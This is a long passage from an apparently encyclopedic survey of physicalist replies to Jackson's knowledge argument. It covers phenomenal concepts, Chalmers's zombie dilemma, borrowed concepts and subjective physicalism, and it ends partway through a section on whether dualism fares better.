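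Many philosophers objected that the account rules out thoughts that people obviously have. After Mary has seen a rose and gone back to her reading, she can think "I am not now having *that* experience, or even imagining it." If her concept always had to contain the experience or a copy of it, this thought would be false whenever she had it. Balog can answer by distinguishing basic uses of a concept from derivative ones. Mary uses the concept of a lemony taste in a basic way when she tastes a lemon and thinks about the taste, and in a derivative way when she thinks that Sam is tasting one. Only basic uses involve having the experience. A derivative use involves the same concept only if Mary can recognise the taste, when she has it, as the one she was attributing to Sam.

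Joseph Levine doubted that even these accounts capture how close we are to our own experiences. The comparison with quotation shows why. Someone who cannot read Greek can refer to a Greek word by copying it between quotation marks, even though the word means nothing to her. Similarly, a thought could contain an experience without its thinker being aware of what the experience is like. A quotational account still has to explain why having the experience in the thought amounts to knowing what it is like.

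### Papineau's change of mind

Papineau gave up the quotational account a few years later. He had come to think that phenomenal concepts are not demonstratives, and that the word "experience" in his formula caused problems. If we form the general concept of experience by noticing what seeing red, smelling roses and so on have in common, we must already be able to think about those particular experiences, which is what the formula was supposed to explain. If instead we take the concept from our everyday theory of the mind, it will include the idea that experiences affect behaviour. Epiphenomenalism, the view Jackson held in 1982, would then contradict itself. Papineau is not an epiphenomenalist, but he did not think the view was false simply because of what our concepts mean.

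Papineau's new account begins with a bird you see in your garden. You think "I haven't seen *that* in here before," and later you picture the bird and wonder whether *that* was a migrant. Although "that" sounds like a demonstrative, which can refer to something different each time you use it, your concept keeps referring to the same bird, so you can collect information about it. He suggested that you have stored a sensory template, which becomes active when you see the bird again or imagine it.

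You can use the same template to think about that particular bird or about its species. Papineau held that which one you are thinking about depends on what information you are prepared to carry over from one encounter to the next. If you notice that the bird has a missing claw and expect to see that next time, you are thinking about the individual. If you notice that it eats seeds and expect the same of others like it, you are thinking about the species. And if you expect that what you have encountered will stop when you close your eyes, go fuzzy when you are tired and become more detailed as you walk closer, you are thinking about your experience of seeing the bird. On this account, a phenomenal concept is just a perceptual template used to think about experiences.

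Mary lacks the concept in her room because she has not acquired the template by seeing a red surface. Once she has it, she can also store what she knows about the experience in a separate mental file that has no sensory content, and use that file when she thinks "I am not now having *that* experience."

The account also explains why, when we try to attend to our experience of a bird, we only look harder at the bird. We use the same template to think about the bird and the experience, so the two thoughts feel the same. Jackson had treated this diaphanousness as evidence for representationalism, but if Papineau is right, it may result more from how we think about experiences than from their nature.

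In this account, however, a phenomenal concept refers to an experience because of the information it collects, not because of how it feels to use it. Papineau acknowledged that a mental symbol with no feel could collect the same information and so refer to the same experience, and he saw nothing wrong with this. Explaining reference this way makes it easier to believe that a brain could have such concepts, but harder to see why having one should amount to knowing what red is like. A person who had only the file, without the feel, could think about seeing red, and Papineau did not insist that her concept should be called "phenomenal".

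### Why one fact would look like two

If Mary learns no new fact, physicalists should be able to explain why she seems to. The basic explanation is the same on all these accounts. Nobody can connect physical and phenomenal concepts by reasoning alone, so we seem able to imagine that everything Mary knew in her room was true but what she learned outside was false. We take this to be a real possibility and conclude that she learned a further fact. Defenders of the strategy say it is not possible, because the same fact makes both pieces of knowledge true.

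In his 1998 postscript, Jackson called the intuition about Mary "strong but mistaken", and he came to attribute the mistake to the way experiences represent the world. Defenders of phenomenal concepts attribute it instead to the way we think about experiences. They can therefore say that Mary's new knowledge is genuine and that she is wrong only if she thinks it is about something non-physical.

Papineau thinks more is needed, because people feel that pains are different from brain states even before they hear any arguments, and he still feels this himself. He compares them with someone who thinks that Cicero and Tully were two men. It seems to such a person that they were in fact different people, not merely that they might have been.

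His explanation relies on a feature that his two accounts share. When you think about pain with a phenomenal concept, you have a pain or imagine one. When you think about the activity of certain neurons, you feel nothing of the kind, so this way of thinking seems to leave the pain out. It does leave the pain out in the sense that it doesn't produce any, but it can still be *about* the pain, just as you can think about measles without catching it. Papineau uses the term "antipathetic fallacy" for the easy mistake of concluding that a thought isn't about pain because it doesn't produce any.

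Sundström, in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, argues that this explanation is incorrect. William Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, offers an alternative that is compatible with dualism and does not accuse anyone of faulty reasoning. Papineau's proposal does describe a way people could come to believe in two properties when there was only one. But the quotation marks that inspired his earlier account suggest that the proposal is incomplete. In the sentence "'Zymurgy' is the last word in the dictionary", the word appears at the beginning and only a description of it at the end. The description leaves out the word just as talk of neurons leaves out the pain, but nobody persistently feels that the sentence must be about two different words. Papineau could reply that a pain is much more vivid than a printed word, so we are more likely to notice when it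 is missing. His explanation would then depend on the vividness of pain, which a dualist would ask him to explain in physical terms too.

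## Do phenomenal concepts answer the argument?

A physicalist who says that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept has to show that her old and new concepts could pick out the same physical property, and that a wholly physical creature could have the new one. Many philosophers doubt this. Some dualists argue that the new concept must involve a non-physical property, and a few physicalists have come to think that Mary gains no new concept.

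### Two concepts and two properties

One objection predates Jackson's Mary thought experiment. J. J. C. Smart, who helped to interest Jackson in physicalism, discussed it in 1959 and thought he had first heard it from the philosopher Max Black. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block considers it one of the major arguments for dualism, though he aims to refute it. He writes that Stephen White has done more than anyone to sharpen it.

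The argument starts from ordinary cases like that of Venus, which people can think of by way of two different properties, being visible before sunrise and being visible after sunset. Now suppose that an experience of red is a brain state. Applied to Mary, White's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Mary can have both a physical and a phenomenal concept of this brain state and still be unable to tell by reasoning that they are concepts of the same thing.
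2. Two concepts can be related in this way only if they pick the thing out by different properties.
3. Her phenomenal concept picks out the brain state by how it feels.
4. If how it feels were a physical property, she could have a physical concept of that property too, and would be just as unable to connect it with her phenomenal concept. The same problem would arise again.
5. Therefore, how it feels is a non-physical property.

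The argument depends mainly on its second step. *What is a Phenomenal Concept?* gives the reason for this step, which is that otherwise nothing would explain how two unconnected concepts came to refer to the same thing. Loar rejected the step because he thought a phenomenal concept refers directly to a physical property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White replied that Loar could not then satisfactorily explain why people have to discover that an experience is a brain state rather than work it out by reasoning.

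Block tried to answer White by distinguishing two things that philosophers mean by "mode of presentation". A cognitive mode of presentation belongs to the thinker, and includes whatever about her concept explains how she reasons with it. A metaphysical mode of presentation is a property of the thing she is thinking about, by which her concept picks it out. The two concepts of Venus differ in both modes. But Block argues that two concepts can differ in their cognitive modes while picking out their object by the same property.

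Shape may be an example. A person blind from birth knows by touch what a square is. If she gains her sight, she may look at a square and not realise that it is the shape she has often felt. She is thinking about the same property, squareness, in two different ways. Block can say the same about Mary. An experience of red is part of her thought when she uses her phenomenal concept but not when she uses her textbook concept. This difference is in Mary, and for all the argument shows, it may be physical.

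A dualist will answer that the woman fails to recognise the square because squares look one way and feel another, and that these appearances are two properties. When Mary sees a tomato, she notices how the experience feels, and saying that this feel has a hidden physical nature does not explain the aspect apparent to her. Block can insist that the feel is identical to the physical property, presented in a new way. His distinction shows that a physicalist does not have to accept White's second step, but it does not give people who find that step obvious a reason to reject it.

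### Do phenomenal concepts reveal what experiences are?

Loar and Block both hold that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences directly. Some of their opponents think this makes physicalism harder to defend. A person can drink water all her life without knowing what it is, because its chemical nature is hidden from her. Pain does not seem to have a hidden nature, since someone who attends to her pain seems to know, without help from science, what it is for something to be a pain.

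Martine Nida-Rümelin developed this idea into an account of what she calls grasping a property. A person grasps a property when they understand what having it essentially consists in. She thinks phenomenal concepts let us grasp the properties of our experiences. Philip Goff similarly calls a concept transparent if it reveals the nature of what it refers to.

Goff accepts that the story of Mary does not refute physicalism by itself, since she may have learned an old fact in a new way. He thinks it does refute one kind, which he calls pure physicalism, if her new concept is transparent. In that case, she learns the nature of an experience of red when she sees a tomato. But if pure physicalism is true, she already knew its complete nature from the physical truths, so she should have had nothing left to learn about it. A physicalist can still reply that she learned it in a new way. However, if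 Mary understood the whole nature of something under one concept and then under another, it is hard to see how she could fail to notice that it was the same thing.

Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, replies that a concept might reveal something's nature in two senses. If experiences are physical, a phenomenal concept does not reveal their nature in the sense of showing them to be physical. But a person who attends to her own pain has the pain itself in her thought, and so knows what it is like to have it. Balog thinks this is revealing enough. She suggests that physicalists should say that an experience is present in a thought, rather than that the thinker grasps its essence. Dualists could accept that description too, though they would say it leaves something out.

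Goff argues, in *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, that the a posteriori physicalists who give such replies depart from the intuitive view of our concepts as radically as David Lewis and David Armstrong did. On the intuitive view, which dualists accept, we can think of pain in terms of how it feels, independently of what it causes. Lewis and Armstrong rejected this view by analysing pain in terms of its causes and effects. A posteriori physicalism seemed attractive because it agreed with dualists about our concepts and disagreed with them only about the world. If Goff is right, a posteriori physicalists cannot claim to respect what most people believe about experience any better than Jackson does.

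The weak point in Goff's argument is the evidence that phenomenal concepts are transparent, which is mostly that they seem to be. People have wrongly thought they fully understood a concept before. Before Einstein, almost anyone would have said they understood what it is for two events to happen at the same time, and few suspected that whether they did could depend on how an observer was moving. A dualist can reply that distant events are outside us and pain is not. That difference is real, but it does not obviously guarantee that we understand everything essential about pain by feeling it.

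### Chalmers's dilemma

Physicalists want an account of phenomenal concepts to explain why we have knowledge of our experiences that we could not have worked out from physics. They also want physics to explain, at least in principle, how we come to have these concepts. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006), Chalmers argued that no account can meet both demands.

Chalmers used the idea of a zombie, a creature physically identical to one of us but without any experience. Most a posteriori physicalists believe that zombies are impossible but conceivable, meaning that reasoning alone cannot rule them out. Chalmers assumed only that if we can conceive of one thing without another, the first does not fully explain the second. He did not assume that whatever is conceivable is possible, since his opponents would deny this. Someone who understands how water molecules move and attract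 one another, for example, cannot coherently imagine them doing all this while the water fails to flow. If she could, the molecules' behavior would not fully explain why water flows.

Let P be the complete physical truth, and let C be whatever the physicalist says is special about our concepts of experience. Chalmers's argument then runs:

1. Either we can conceive of P being true without C, or we cannot.
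2. If we can, then P does not explain C.
3. If we cannot, then zombies would have the special concepts that C describes, because P is true of them.
4. But zombies would not know what we know about experience.
5. So if zombies would have these concepts, the concepts do not explain our knowledge.
6. Therefore, either P does not explain C, or C does not explain our knowledge.

To support the fourth step, Chalmers imagined Zombie Mary leaving her black-and-white room. When she sees a tomato, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can also think "I am in this state now." But for her "all is dark inside", so there is nothing for her to find out about the character of her experience. He also imagined two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function, and the other denies this. According to both dualists and a posteriori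 physicalists, the first speaker would be right in our world, but in the zombie world the second seems to be right.

Chalmers tested the argument on several accounts, including the quotational one, on which a thought about an experience contains that experience. He agreed that if an engineer built a brain that could put one of its own states, N, inside a larger state that means "that state: N", the brain might know that it was in that state. But the engineer could replace N with a different state, M, that played the same role, and there is no reason to expect the brain to notice. It would not know what N is like in itself. Mary's knowledge is different, because if tomatoes had given her the experience that limes give other people, she would have learned something else.

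The account looks better if we begin by saying that Mary's thought contains an experience of red, since we would then expect her to know something substantial about it. But this assumes that she has experiences and that having one lets her know what it is like, which are the things a physicalist needed to explain. Chalmers himself has a quotational account of this second kind, but as a dualist he can treat a person's acquaintance with her experiences as a basic feature of the world.

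### Could a zombie know as much as we do?

Several replies to Chalmers concern the fourth step. A physicalist might say that Mary learns no more than Zombie Mary does, because she learns only that she is in *this* state. Chalmers answered by contrasting Mary's knowledge with knowledge of who one is. He could know every objective fact about the world and still not know that he was David Chalmers. Nobody else who knew those facts could be ignorant of this in the same way, because the ignorance depends on being him. But anyone, anywhere, could know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. So what she learns does not seem to be a fact about which state is "this" one.

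A physicalist might say instead that Zombie Mary learns as much as Mary does. She has no experiences, but she might have some other kind of state, which Chalmers called "schmenomenal", and know about it as well as we know about our experiences. According to Chalmers, Papineau takes something like this view of a silicon creature that functions as we do but has no experiences. Chalmers allowed that a creature with such states might be conceivable, but he said that people who imagine a zombie imagine a creature with a much poorer inner life than ours, not an equally rich one of a different kind.

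Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara objects that Chalmers misunderstands why zombies do not share our situation, which is that they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a creature must have all our mental states to be in our situation, then no zombie can be in it, whether or not our concepts explain what we know. This objection has some force. We would not reject an explanation of how people recognise their friends' faces just because it did not apply to people without friends. But physicalists promised to explain Mary's knowledge by describing her concepts in physical terms. If they now have to add that she has experiences and a zombie does not, the added claim seems to explain more than the concepts do.

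Physicalists can also escape the dilemma by denying that we have the knowledge Chalmers wants explained. A physical account of our concepts might explain why we *believe* that Mary learns something she could not have deduced, and zombies could have the same belief. Chalmers agreed that this strategy is important, but said it suits physicalists who reject the knowledge intuition, such as Dennett and the later Jackson. He aimed his dilemma only at those who accept that Mary learns a truth she could not have worked out. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument* (Sasaki 2025) defends an illusionist answer to the dilemma. Defenders of phenomenal concepts who adopt that answer lose the advantage of agreeing with most people about Mary.

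### Balog's defence

Balog concedes a good deal to Chalmers. On her account, when a person attends to her own pain, the pain is part of her thought about it. Balog agrees that if we describe this arrangement using the word "pain", the physical facts do not explain it, because we can conceive of zombies that lack it. She also agrees that if we describe it in the language of neuroscience, it does not explain our knowledge of pain. Someone who read that one brain state contained another would not see why this should amount to knowing how anything feels.

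But if physicalism is true, both descriptions are of the same fact. The physical facts explain it under one description, and it explains what we know about our experiences under the other. Balog thinks a physicalist can accept both of Chalmers's conclusions, because they show only gaps in what we can explain to ourselves, which phenomenal concepts would produce even in a wholly physical world.

Something similar can happen with people's names. A historian might use family letters to explain why Samuel Clemens went to Nevada. A critic might explain why *Roughing It* describes silver miners so well by pointing out that Mark Twain had been to Nevada. If neither knows that Clemens was Twain, they cannot connect their explanations, even though both involve the same fact. They could find out that Clemens was Twain by learning more about his life, whereas on Balog's view nobody could deduce that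 a certain neural state was a pain, however much they learned about the brain. So her defence relies on the kind of identity that Jackson and Chalmers had called unlike any other we know of.

Chalmers had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that if physicalists already have a good reason to think that a gap in explanation does not show a gap in the world, they can use it to answer the knowledge argument directly, without phenomenal concepts. Otherwise, an account of phenomenal concepts that leaves its own explanatory gap will not give them one. Balog denies that her reasoning is circular in any damaging way. She says that physicalists can deny the dualist's principle that gaps in explanation indicate gaps in the world and also explain why it seems true when it is false. She adds that dualists rely on that principle when they reject her explanation, so they also assume what they need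 to prove.

Balog calls the result a stalemate. Each side can defend itself if it is allowed its own central assumption, and she knows of no neutral principle that would settle which assumption is right. She thinks a stalemate is good enough for physicalists, since it means the arguments about Mary and zombies do not force them to give up their view. But she also says that the gaps make dualism reasonable, and even plausible.

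Chalmers and Balog disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers said that he was not trying to refute a posteriori physicalism in this paper, only to show that phenomenal concepts give it no support. Balog argues that it survives, which is a weaker claim than saying that phenomenal concepts support it. If both are right, a theory of phenomenal concepts will not tell someone who is undecided about physicalism whether to accept it. Balog expects the choice to depend on which view is simpler and explains more, including how minds affect bodies. Jackson changed his mind in the 1990s because of that last issue.

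### What if Mary had the concept already?

Physicalists often say that Mary could not deduce what seeing red is like because she lacked the concept she needed. In "Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts", Stoljar (2005) objected that this does not explain enough.

His objection depends on distinguishing two reasons someone might be unable to know a statement of the form "if A then B" by reasoning. The statement may not be a priori, or the person may lack a concept needed to understand it. Byrne's monkey has no concept of a plane symmetry group, so it will never conclude that there are as many peanuts on the floor as plane symmetry groups. Yet the statement "if there are seventeen peanuts, there are as many peanuts as plane symmetry groups" is a priori, since a mathematician who understands it can prove it without looking at the floor. Stoljar would call it a priori but not a priori synthesizable,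 meaning that no reasoner, however good, could come to know it starting with only the concepts in its first half.

The psychophysical conditional is "if P then Q", where Q is the complete truth about minds. If nobody can have the concept of an experience without having had the experience, Mary cannot deduce Q from P while she is in her room, so the conditional is not a priori synthesizable. But it may still be a priori. Someone who had seen colours and knew all the physical facts might be able to deduce Q, just as the mathematician can prove what the monkey cannot. A posteriori physicalists believe that nobody could deduce it, however many concepts they had, and the claim that phenomenal concepts require experience does not support this belief.

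An a priori physicalist could even use the point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a physicalist can say that people with the right concepts can know the psychophysical conditional by reasoning, and that Mary does not yet have those concepts. This would explain her ignorance while keeping Jackson's view that physicalism requires the facts about experience to be deducible. Jackson did not adopt this explanation, because he thinks Mary could have made the deduction in her room. The encyclopedia also reports Chalmers's worry that any concept rich enough to explain what Mary learns might have a non-physical component.

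Telles de Menezes, in *A posteriori physicalism and phenomenal concepts*, replies to Stoljar that the obvious answer for an a posteriori physicalist is that phenomenal concepts have special features besides requiring experience. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, emphasise that these concepts are isolated from all others. However much a person knows about brains and behaviour, she can always think that all of it might be true while this feeling is absent. Christopher Hill suggested that we use phenomenal and physical concepts in different kinds of reasoning, which rely on different mental faculties. Balog thinks that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience because it contains one, and that it carries no description that could link it to anything in physics. Each of these proposals, if correct, would apply to people who already have the concept.

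Phenomenal concepts may not be isolated from physical concepts in every possible thinker. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell describes an agent who knows all the general physical facts, has phenomenal concepts, and can immediately tell which experiences go with which physical states because of how her mind works. Yetter-Chappell argues that this agent knows the connections a priori. If so, the isolation of our concepts is a peculiarity of human brains, and a better reasoner could see that P entails Q.

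Yetter-Chappell's conclusion depends on whether her agent reasons her way to the answer. Someone whose brain made her think "alcohol" whenever she read the formula CH3CH2OH would always be right, but few people would say that she had worked out by reasoning what the formula stood for. An a posteriori physicalist can say the same of Yetter-Chappell's agent. Yetter-Chappell can answer that her agent also understands both concepts and uses them as any competent thinker with such a mind would. If that is enough for a priori knowledge, most physicalists have misdescribed their own position, and Jackson was right about what they should say.

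### Borrowed concepts

So far both sides have assumed that Mary lacks a concept while she is in her room. Derek Ball denied this in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), and so did Michael Tye in the same year, when he gave up phenomenal concepts in favour of the acquaintance hypothesis. Both rely on social externalism, the view that a person can have a concept partly because of her relations to other speakers.

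The best-known example comes from Tyler Burge. A man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. She explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must already have had the concept, despite not knowing something basic about the disease. He could have it because he had picked up the word from people who understood it better. Similarly, Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still wonder whether there were elms in the park.

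Ball thinks that Mary can pick up concepts of colour experience in the same way. In her room, she can agree with people outside that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. If she believes this, she must already have the concept of seeing red. When she leaves, what she sees may delight her, but she does not acquire a new concept. If a phenomenal concept is one that people can normally have only after having the experience, then there are no phenomenal concepts.

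This takes away the most popular physicalist reply, but Ball argues that it does not help dualists, because the knowledge argument needs phenomenal concepts as well. If there is something Mary cannot know in her room, either she can think it without being able to know whether it is true, or she cannot think it at all. Ball takes Nida-Rümelin's Marianna as an example of the first kind. In his version, she enters a room with unlabelled splashes of coloured paint and wonders whether *this* is what it is like to see red. He argues that she is ignorant only because she does not know what the paint is made of or what light it reflects. If she knew these physical facts, she could work out the answer, so she does not have complete physical knowledge.

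That leaves the possibility that Mary cannot even think what she later learns. Nothing is wrong with her reasoning, so she must be able to combine any concepts she has. Perhaps the thought contains a word such as "this" that she cannot use yet, but then the thought might be about something physical. Ball concludes that the knowledge argument works only if Mary lacks a concept, and he thinks she has all the concepts she needs.

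His claim about Marianna is open to question. Suppose she finds out that one of the splashes reflects light in the way that tomatoes do. She can then conclude that seeing red is like *this*, but only because she can see the splash and notice what experience it gives her. She has not deduced the answer from the physical facts alone. A physicalist can say that what she notices is also a physical fact, but Marianna's story was meant to test that conclusion. If her observation counts as extra information, she may be someone who can think the crucial thought but cannot deduce it from physics.

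### Having a concept and mastering it

In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter grants for the sake of argument that Mary can borrow concepts of colour experience, but replies that what matters is whether she has mastered them. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers has the concept but cannot prove that there are infinitely many of them. Nobody would conclude from this that the theorem is not a priori, but if a perfect reasoner who had mastered the concept could not prove it either, that would be good evidence that it is not. In Alter's view, Mary has at most a borrowed concept of seeing red until she leaves her room, and she masters it only outside.

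Ball had anticipated this reply. The man with the mistaken idea about arthritis could learn from his doctor that it affects only the joints. Ball asked why, if Mary has a concept of seeing red, other people can't tell her whatever she needs to know about it. Alter answers that they can, but that she will know it only in the way someone who knows no chemistry knows that water is H2O. More information from the doctor may be enough to give the patient mastery when the facts are about arthritis, but it seems that no amount of information will do this for Mary when the facts are about what red is like.

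Tye raised another difficulty. He imagined saying that a certain tree is an elm while relying on experts for his grasp of what an elm is. He can already know that this is true, so if he later becomes an expert and says it again, he does not discover anything. Likewise, if Mary gains only mastery, she does not make a discovery. Alter compares her instead with an ancient Greek philosopher who hears from a reliable source that matter is energy. The philosopher has no idea what this involves until he learns modern physics, and it seems natural to say that he then discovers something.

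In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball points out that the Greek philosopher learns a great deal of physics. These new facts are enough to explain why he seems to make a discovery, whereas Alter has conceded that Mary may learn no new fact. It would also be very odd for the philosopher to say "I never knew that matter is energy, but now I know", because he did know, while Mary can naturally say that she never knew what it was like to see red. So the comparison does not explain what is distinctive about her.

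Ball also doubts that "mastery" names any one thing. One pianist may play fast but without feeling, and another may improvise brilliantly but be unable to read music. Saying that neither has mastered the piano doesn't specify what each lacks. Mastering a concept can likewise involve knowing facts, recognising examples, reasoning well or having had certain experiences. Someone who believes that 1 is a prime number has not fully mastered the concept of a prime, but she can still prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mary's lack of experience might similarly make no difference to what she can deduce.

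Ball's most damaging criticism is that Alter's appeal to mastery fails against physicalism on either of two readings of what physicalism requires. It might require that someone who has mastered all the relevant concepts could deduce the facts about experience. Mary's case does not test that requirement, because she has not mastered those concepts while in her room. Or it might require that the deduction itself produce the mastery. That is too strict, because arthritis is physical, yet nobody expects a person to master the concept of arthritis by reasoning from the physics of joints.

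Alter can reply by changing the example. In a footnote, he follows Chalmers in noting that even after Mary has seen red and mastered the concept, she will not automatically know whether a bat or a Martian has experiences of that kind. She could have a complete physical description of the bat and still wonder. Mary now has all the concepts and all the physical facts, so neither Stoljar's distinction nor Ball's borrowed concepts can explain why she cannot work out the answer.

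But this version of the argument no longer depends on the black-and-white room. In the original story, Mary's surprise at the tomato was evidence that she could not have deduced what seeing red was like. Nothing surprises her when she wonders about the bat, so we have only our conviction that she could not deduce what its experience is like from complete physical knowledge. Jackson thinks this conviction comes from a mistake about experience. A posteriori physicalists accept the conviction, but they cannot explain it by saying that Mary has never had the experience.

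## Does the argument still count against anything?

Some philosophers think Jackson's argument is sound but does not threaten physicalism. They think Mary's discovery refutes an assumption about knowledge that physicalists and dualists can both give up. Others think the argument refutes ordinary physicalism and leads to Russellian monism, the view that consciousness belongs to the inner nature of the things physics describes.

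### What books leave out

In *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, Tim Crane accepts every premise of the argument, including that what Mary learns is a fact. He also accepts the conclusion that not all facts are physical facts. Crane is not a physicalist, but he argues that a physicalist can accept this conclusion too, because of what "fact" and "physical" mean in it.

The word "fact" can mean a truth that someone knows, or the part of reality that makes a truth true. When ancient astronomers discovered that the morning star is the evening star, they learned a new truth about a planet they had already seen. Mary likewise learns a new truth when she thinks "this is what red looks like". Crane therefore finds it confusing to say that she learns an old fact in a new way. But a new truth need not be about a new thing or property, and physicalism is a view about what things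 and properties there are. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap defined it as the view that we can translate every sentence into physical language. Mary's new thought would be a problem for that view, but physicalists no longer define their position that way.

In Jackson's story, the physical facts are whatever Mary can learn in her room. Crane points out that what she learns there need not be about anything physical. If a form of dualism were true and scientists had discovered the laws governing non-physical minds, Mary could learn these laws from her black-and-white books and still not know what red looks like. The only thing her lessons have in common is that nobody needs a particular kind of experience to understand them. In an earlier essay, *Subjective knowledge*, Crane called such knowledge "book-learning". Bertrand Russell had made a similar point in 1927, when he wrote that a blind man can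 know the whole of physics, so what sighted people know and he does not is not part of physics. Russell drew no explicit conclusion about physicalism.

Crane once compared Mary's discovery with one that John Perry describes. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the leaking bag, and realises that he is the one making the mess. He could not have learned this from a book. Crane later decided that the comparison was too simple. Though a demon who knew every objective fact about the supermarket could not correctly think "I am making a mess", she would know exactly what Perry had found out. But a demon who had never seen red could predict that Mary would say "this is what red looks like" without knowing what red looks like.

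Crane argues that one has to add a strong assumption to the story to reach a dualist conclusion. Howard Robinson's version assumes that physical science can express the entire nature of anything physical. Martine Nida-Rümelin and Philip Goff instead assume that experiencing a property reveals its entire nature. A physicalist can reject both assumptions and say that an experience is a brain state with an aspect that people understand only if they have had the experience.

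In a note to his earlier essay, Crane remarks that Jackson could have become a physicalist and still thought the argument sound, if he had described its conclusion differently. But Jackson would also have had to give up his long-held belief that a physicalist must say Mary could deduce what red is like, which Crane thinks was his mistake. A physicalist who takes Crane's advice becomes an a posteriori physicalist and has to answer Jackson's objections to that view. The advice has the advantage of requiring no theory of phenomenal concepts.

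### An argument against objectivism

Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, directs the argument against objectivism, the view that an objective theory of the world can be complete. His version runs:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the objective information about the world.
2. When she leaves, she gains a further understanding of the world.
3. Therefore, all the objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of the world.

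The argument depends on what "objective" means. Howell proposes that a theory is objective only if a person can fully understand a kind of state without being in it. If no theory of experience meets this condition, even God could not fully understand someone's experience of red without experiencing red too.

Howell rejects other meanings of "subjective". If a theory were subjective whenever it concerned things that could not exist without minds, no complete theory of our world could be objective, because our world contains minds. If a theory were subjective only when its truth depended on how someone represents things, the word would not capture what is special about experience, since even someone who believes people have souls can think it an objective matter whether a soul is in bliss or torment.

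A theory also isn't subjective just because its evidence is hard to get. Howell imagines particles called billytrons that only one kind of microscope can detect. The theory of billytrons would still be objective, since the microscope could indicate them with a picture or a sound, and other ways of detecting them are at least logically possible.

He also describes people who read neuroscience the way some musicians read a score and hear the tune in their heads. Suppose Mary was born with a similar gift, so that reading a description of a brain state gives her the corresponding experience. She could then find out what red is like from a black-and-white book. Howell thinks his version of the argument survives this, because the book helps her only by giving her the experience. The example suggests that the room was never essential to the story. It also helps explain why Dennett's RoboMary case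 convinces so few of his opponents, since RoboMary has to put herself into the state that seeing red would produce.

Howell argues that all the plausible physicalist replies concede his point. Whether Mary gains an ability, a concept or a thought about "this" experience, she has to have the experience to gain it. But a supporter of Lewis can still defend objectivism by denying that being able to imagine red is a further understanding of the world. Jackson, who now defends objectivism too, can also deny this, since he came to think that Mary gains abilities and that the objective facts already entail everything about what red is like.

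Howell accepts that someone might find his definition of objectivity too strict. In that case, he says, the two sides agree about Mary and disagree only about what "objectivity" means.

### What does "physical" mean if physics is incomplete?

Howell calls his position subjective physicalism. In his 2007 article, he explains that everything is physical in the sense that all properties and laws depend on microphysical ones, but people can understand some of these properties only by having certain experiences. He later defended the view in a book. In a review of the book titled *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity*, Brown describes the position as giving up objectivity but keeping physicalism. In a later passage that Crane quotes, Howell adds that a complete physics would refer to every property, but studying it would not give us every way of understanding those properties.

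A physicalist who says this can no longer define a physical property as one that physics fully describes. The obvious alternative is to call a fact physical if the microphysical facts necessitate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that this definition is too weak. Emergentists believe that experience is something new that arises when matter becomes sufficiently complex. Those who add that it necessarily arises will agree that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience, but most people would not call them physicalists. Similarly, some moral philosophers believe that goodness is not a natural property, but that the natural facts necessitate which things are good.

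Alex Moran proposed a stricter condition in 2023. According to the encyclopedia, he distinguishes narrowly physical facts, which fundamental physics reveals, from broadly physical facts, which hold wholly because of the narrowly physical ones. A queue at a bus stop depends in this way on where people are standing. Moran thinks that what it is like to see red is a broadly physical fact, which Mary can learn only outside her room. So she can have complete physical knowledge, in the sense of everything she can learn from physics, without knowing all the physical facts.

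This position is clearer than one that appeals to necessity alone. But anyone who knows where the people are standing can work out that there is a queue. Nobody can see how to work out what seeing red is like from the physical facts, so Jackson would ask why we should believe that the dependence is the same kind. A dualist can also ask why something that depends wholly on the physical must itself be physical. Moran has to assume that it must, which some philosophers question, according to the encyclopedia.

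### Coleman and Fred

Coleman (2022) argues in *Fred's red* that Howell and others conflate two kinds of objectivity. A property may be objective because different people can access it, or because someone can know about it without having any special experience. Coleman uses Jackson's story about Fred, who sees an extra colour, to separate the two.

We don't seem able to learn what this colour is like by studying Fred's brain, but we could find out if surgeons gave us a visual system like his. The colour is therefore objective in Coleman's first sense, because anyone with a suitable visual system can get to know it, but not in his second sense, because they still have to see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coleman holds that physicalism requires only the first kind of objectivity, so Mary's discovery does not threaten it.

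This is a reasonable account of why Fred's colour does not seem private in any worrying way, but it gives little support to physicalism. If qualia are non-physical but regularly accompany certain brain states, as Jackson believed in 1982, then anyone who acquires Fred's visual system will still experience his qualia. Non-physical qualia would therefore also be objective in the first sense, so Coleman needs a separate reason to call qualia physical.

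Coleman proposes that mental qualities are specific forms of more general physical properties, as scarlet and crimson are specific forms of red. A physical description might then identify the general property without specifying which form it takes. Coleman distinguishes this theory from Russellian monism, though he says the two are closely related.

### Would dualism do any better?

Churchland objected that the knowledge argument would also refute dualism, using the example of a ghostly substance called ectoplasm. Jackson replied that he was defending non-physical properties, not ectoplasm.

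Nagasawa thinks both men missed the important distinction. He imagines Mark, a thirty-fifth-century scientist who lives in a black-and-white room. Three centuries earlier, someone discovered a mental stuff called X, which underlies all our thoughts and feelings. Mark knows all of physics and the complete science of X, including how X produces every kind of experience. When he leaves his room and sees a tomato, he seems to learn as much as Mary does, whether X is a substance or a property.

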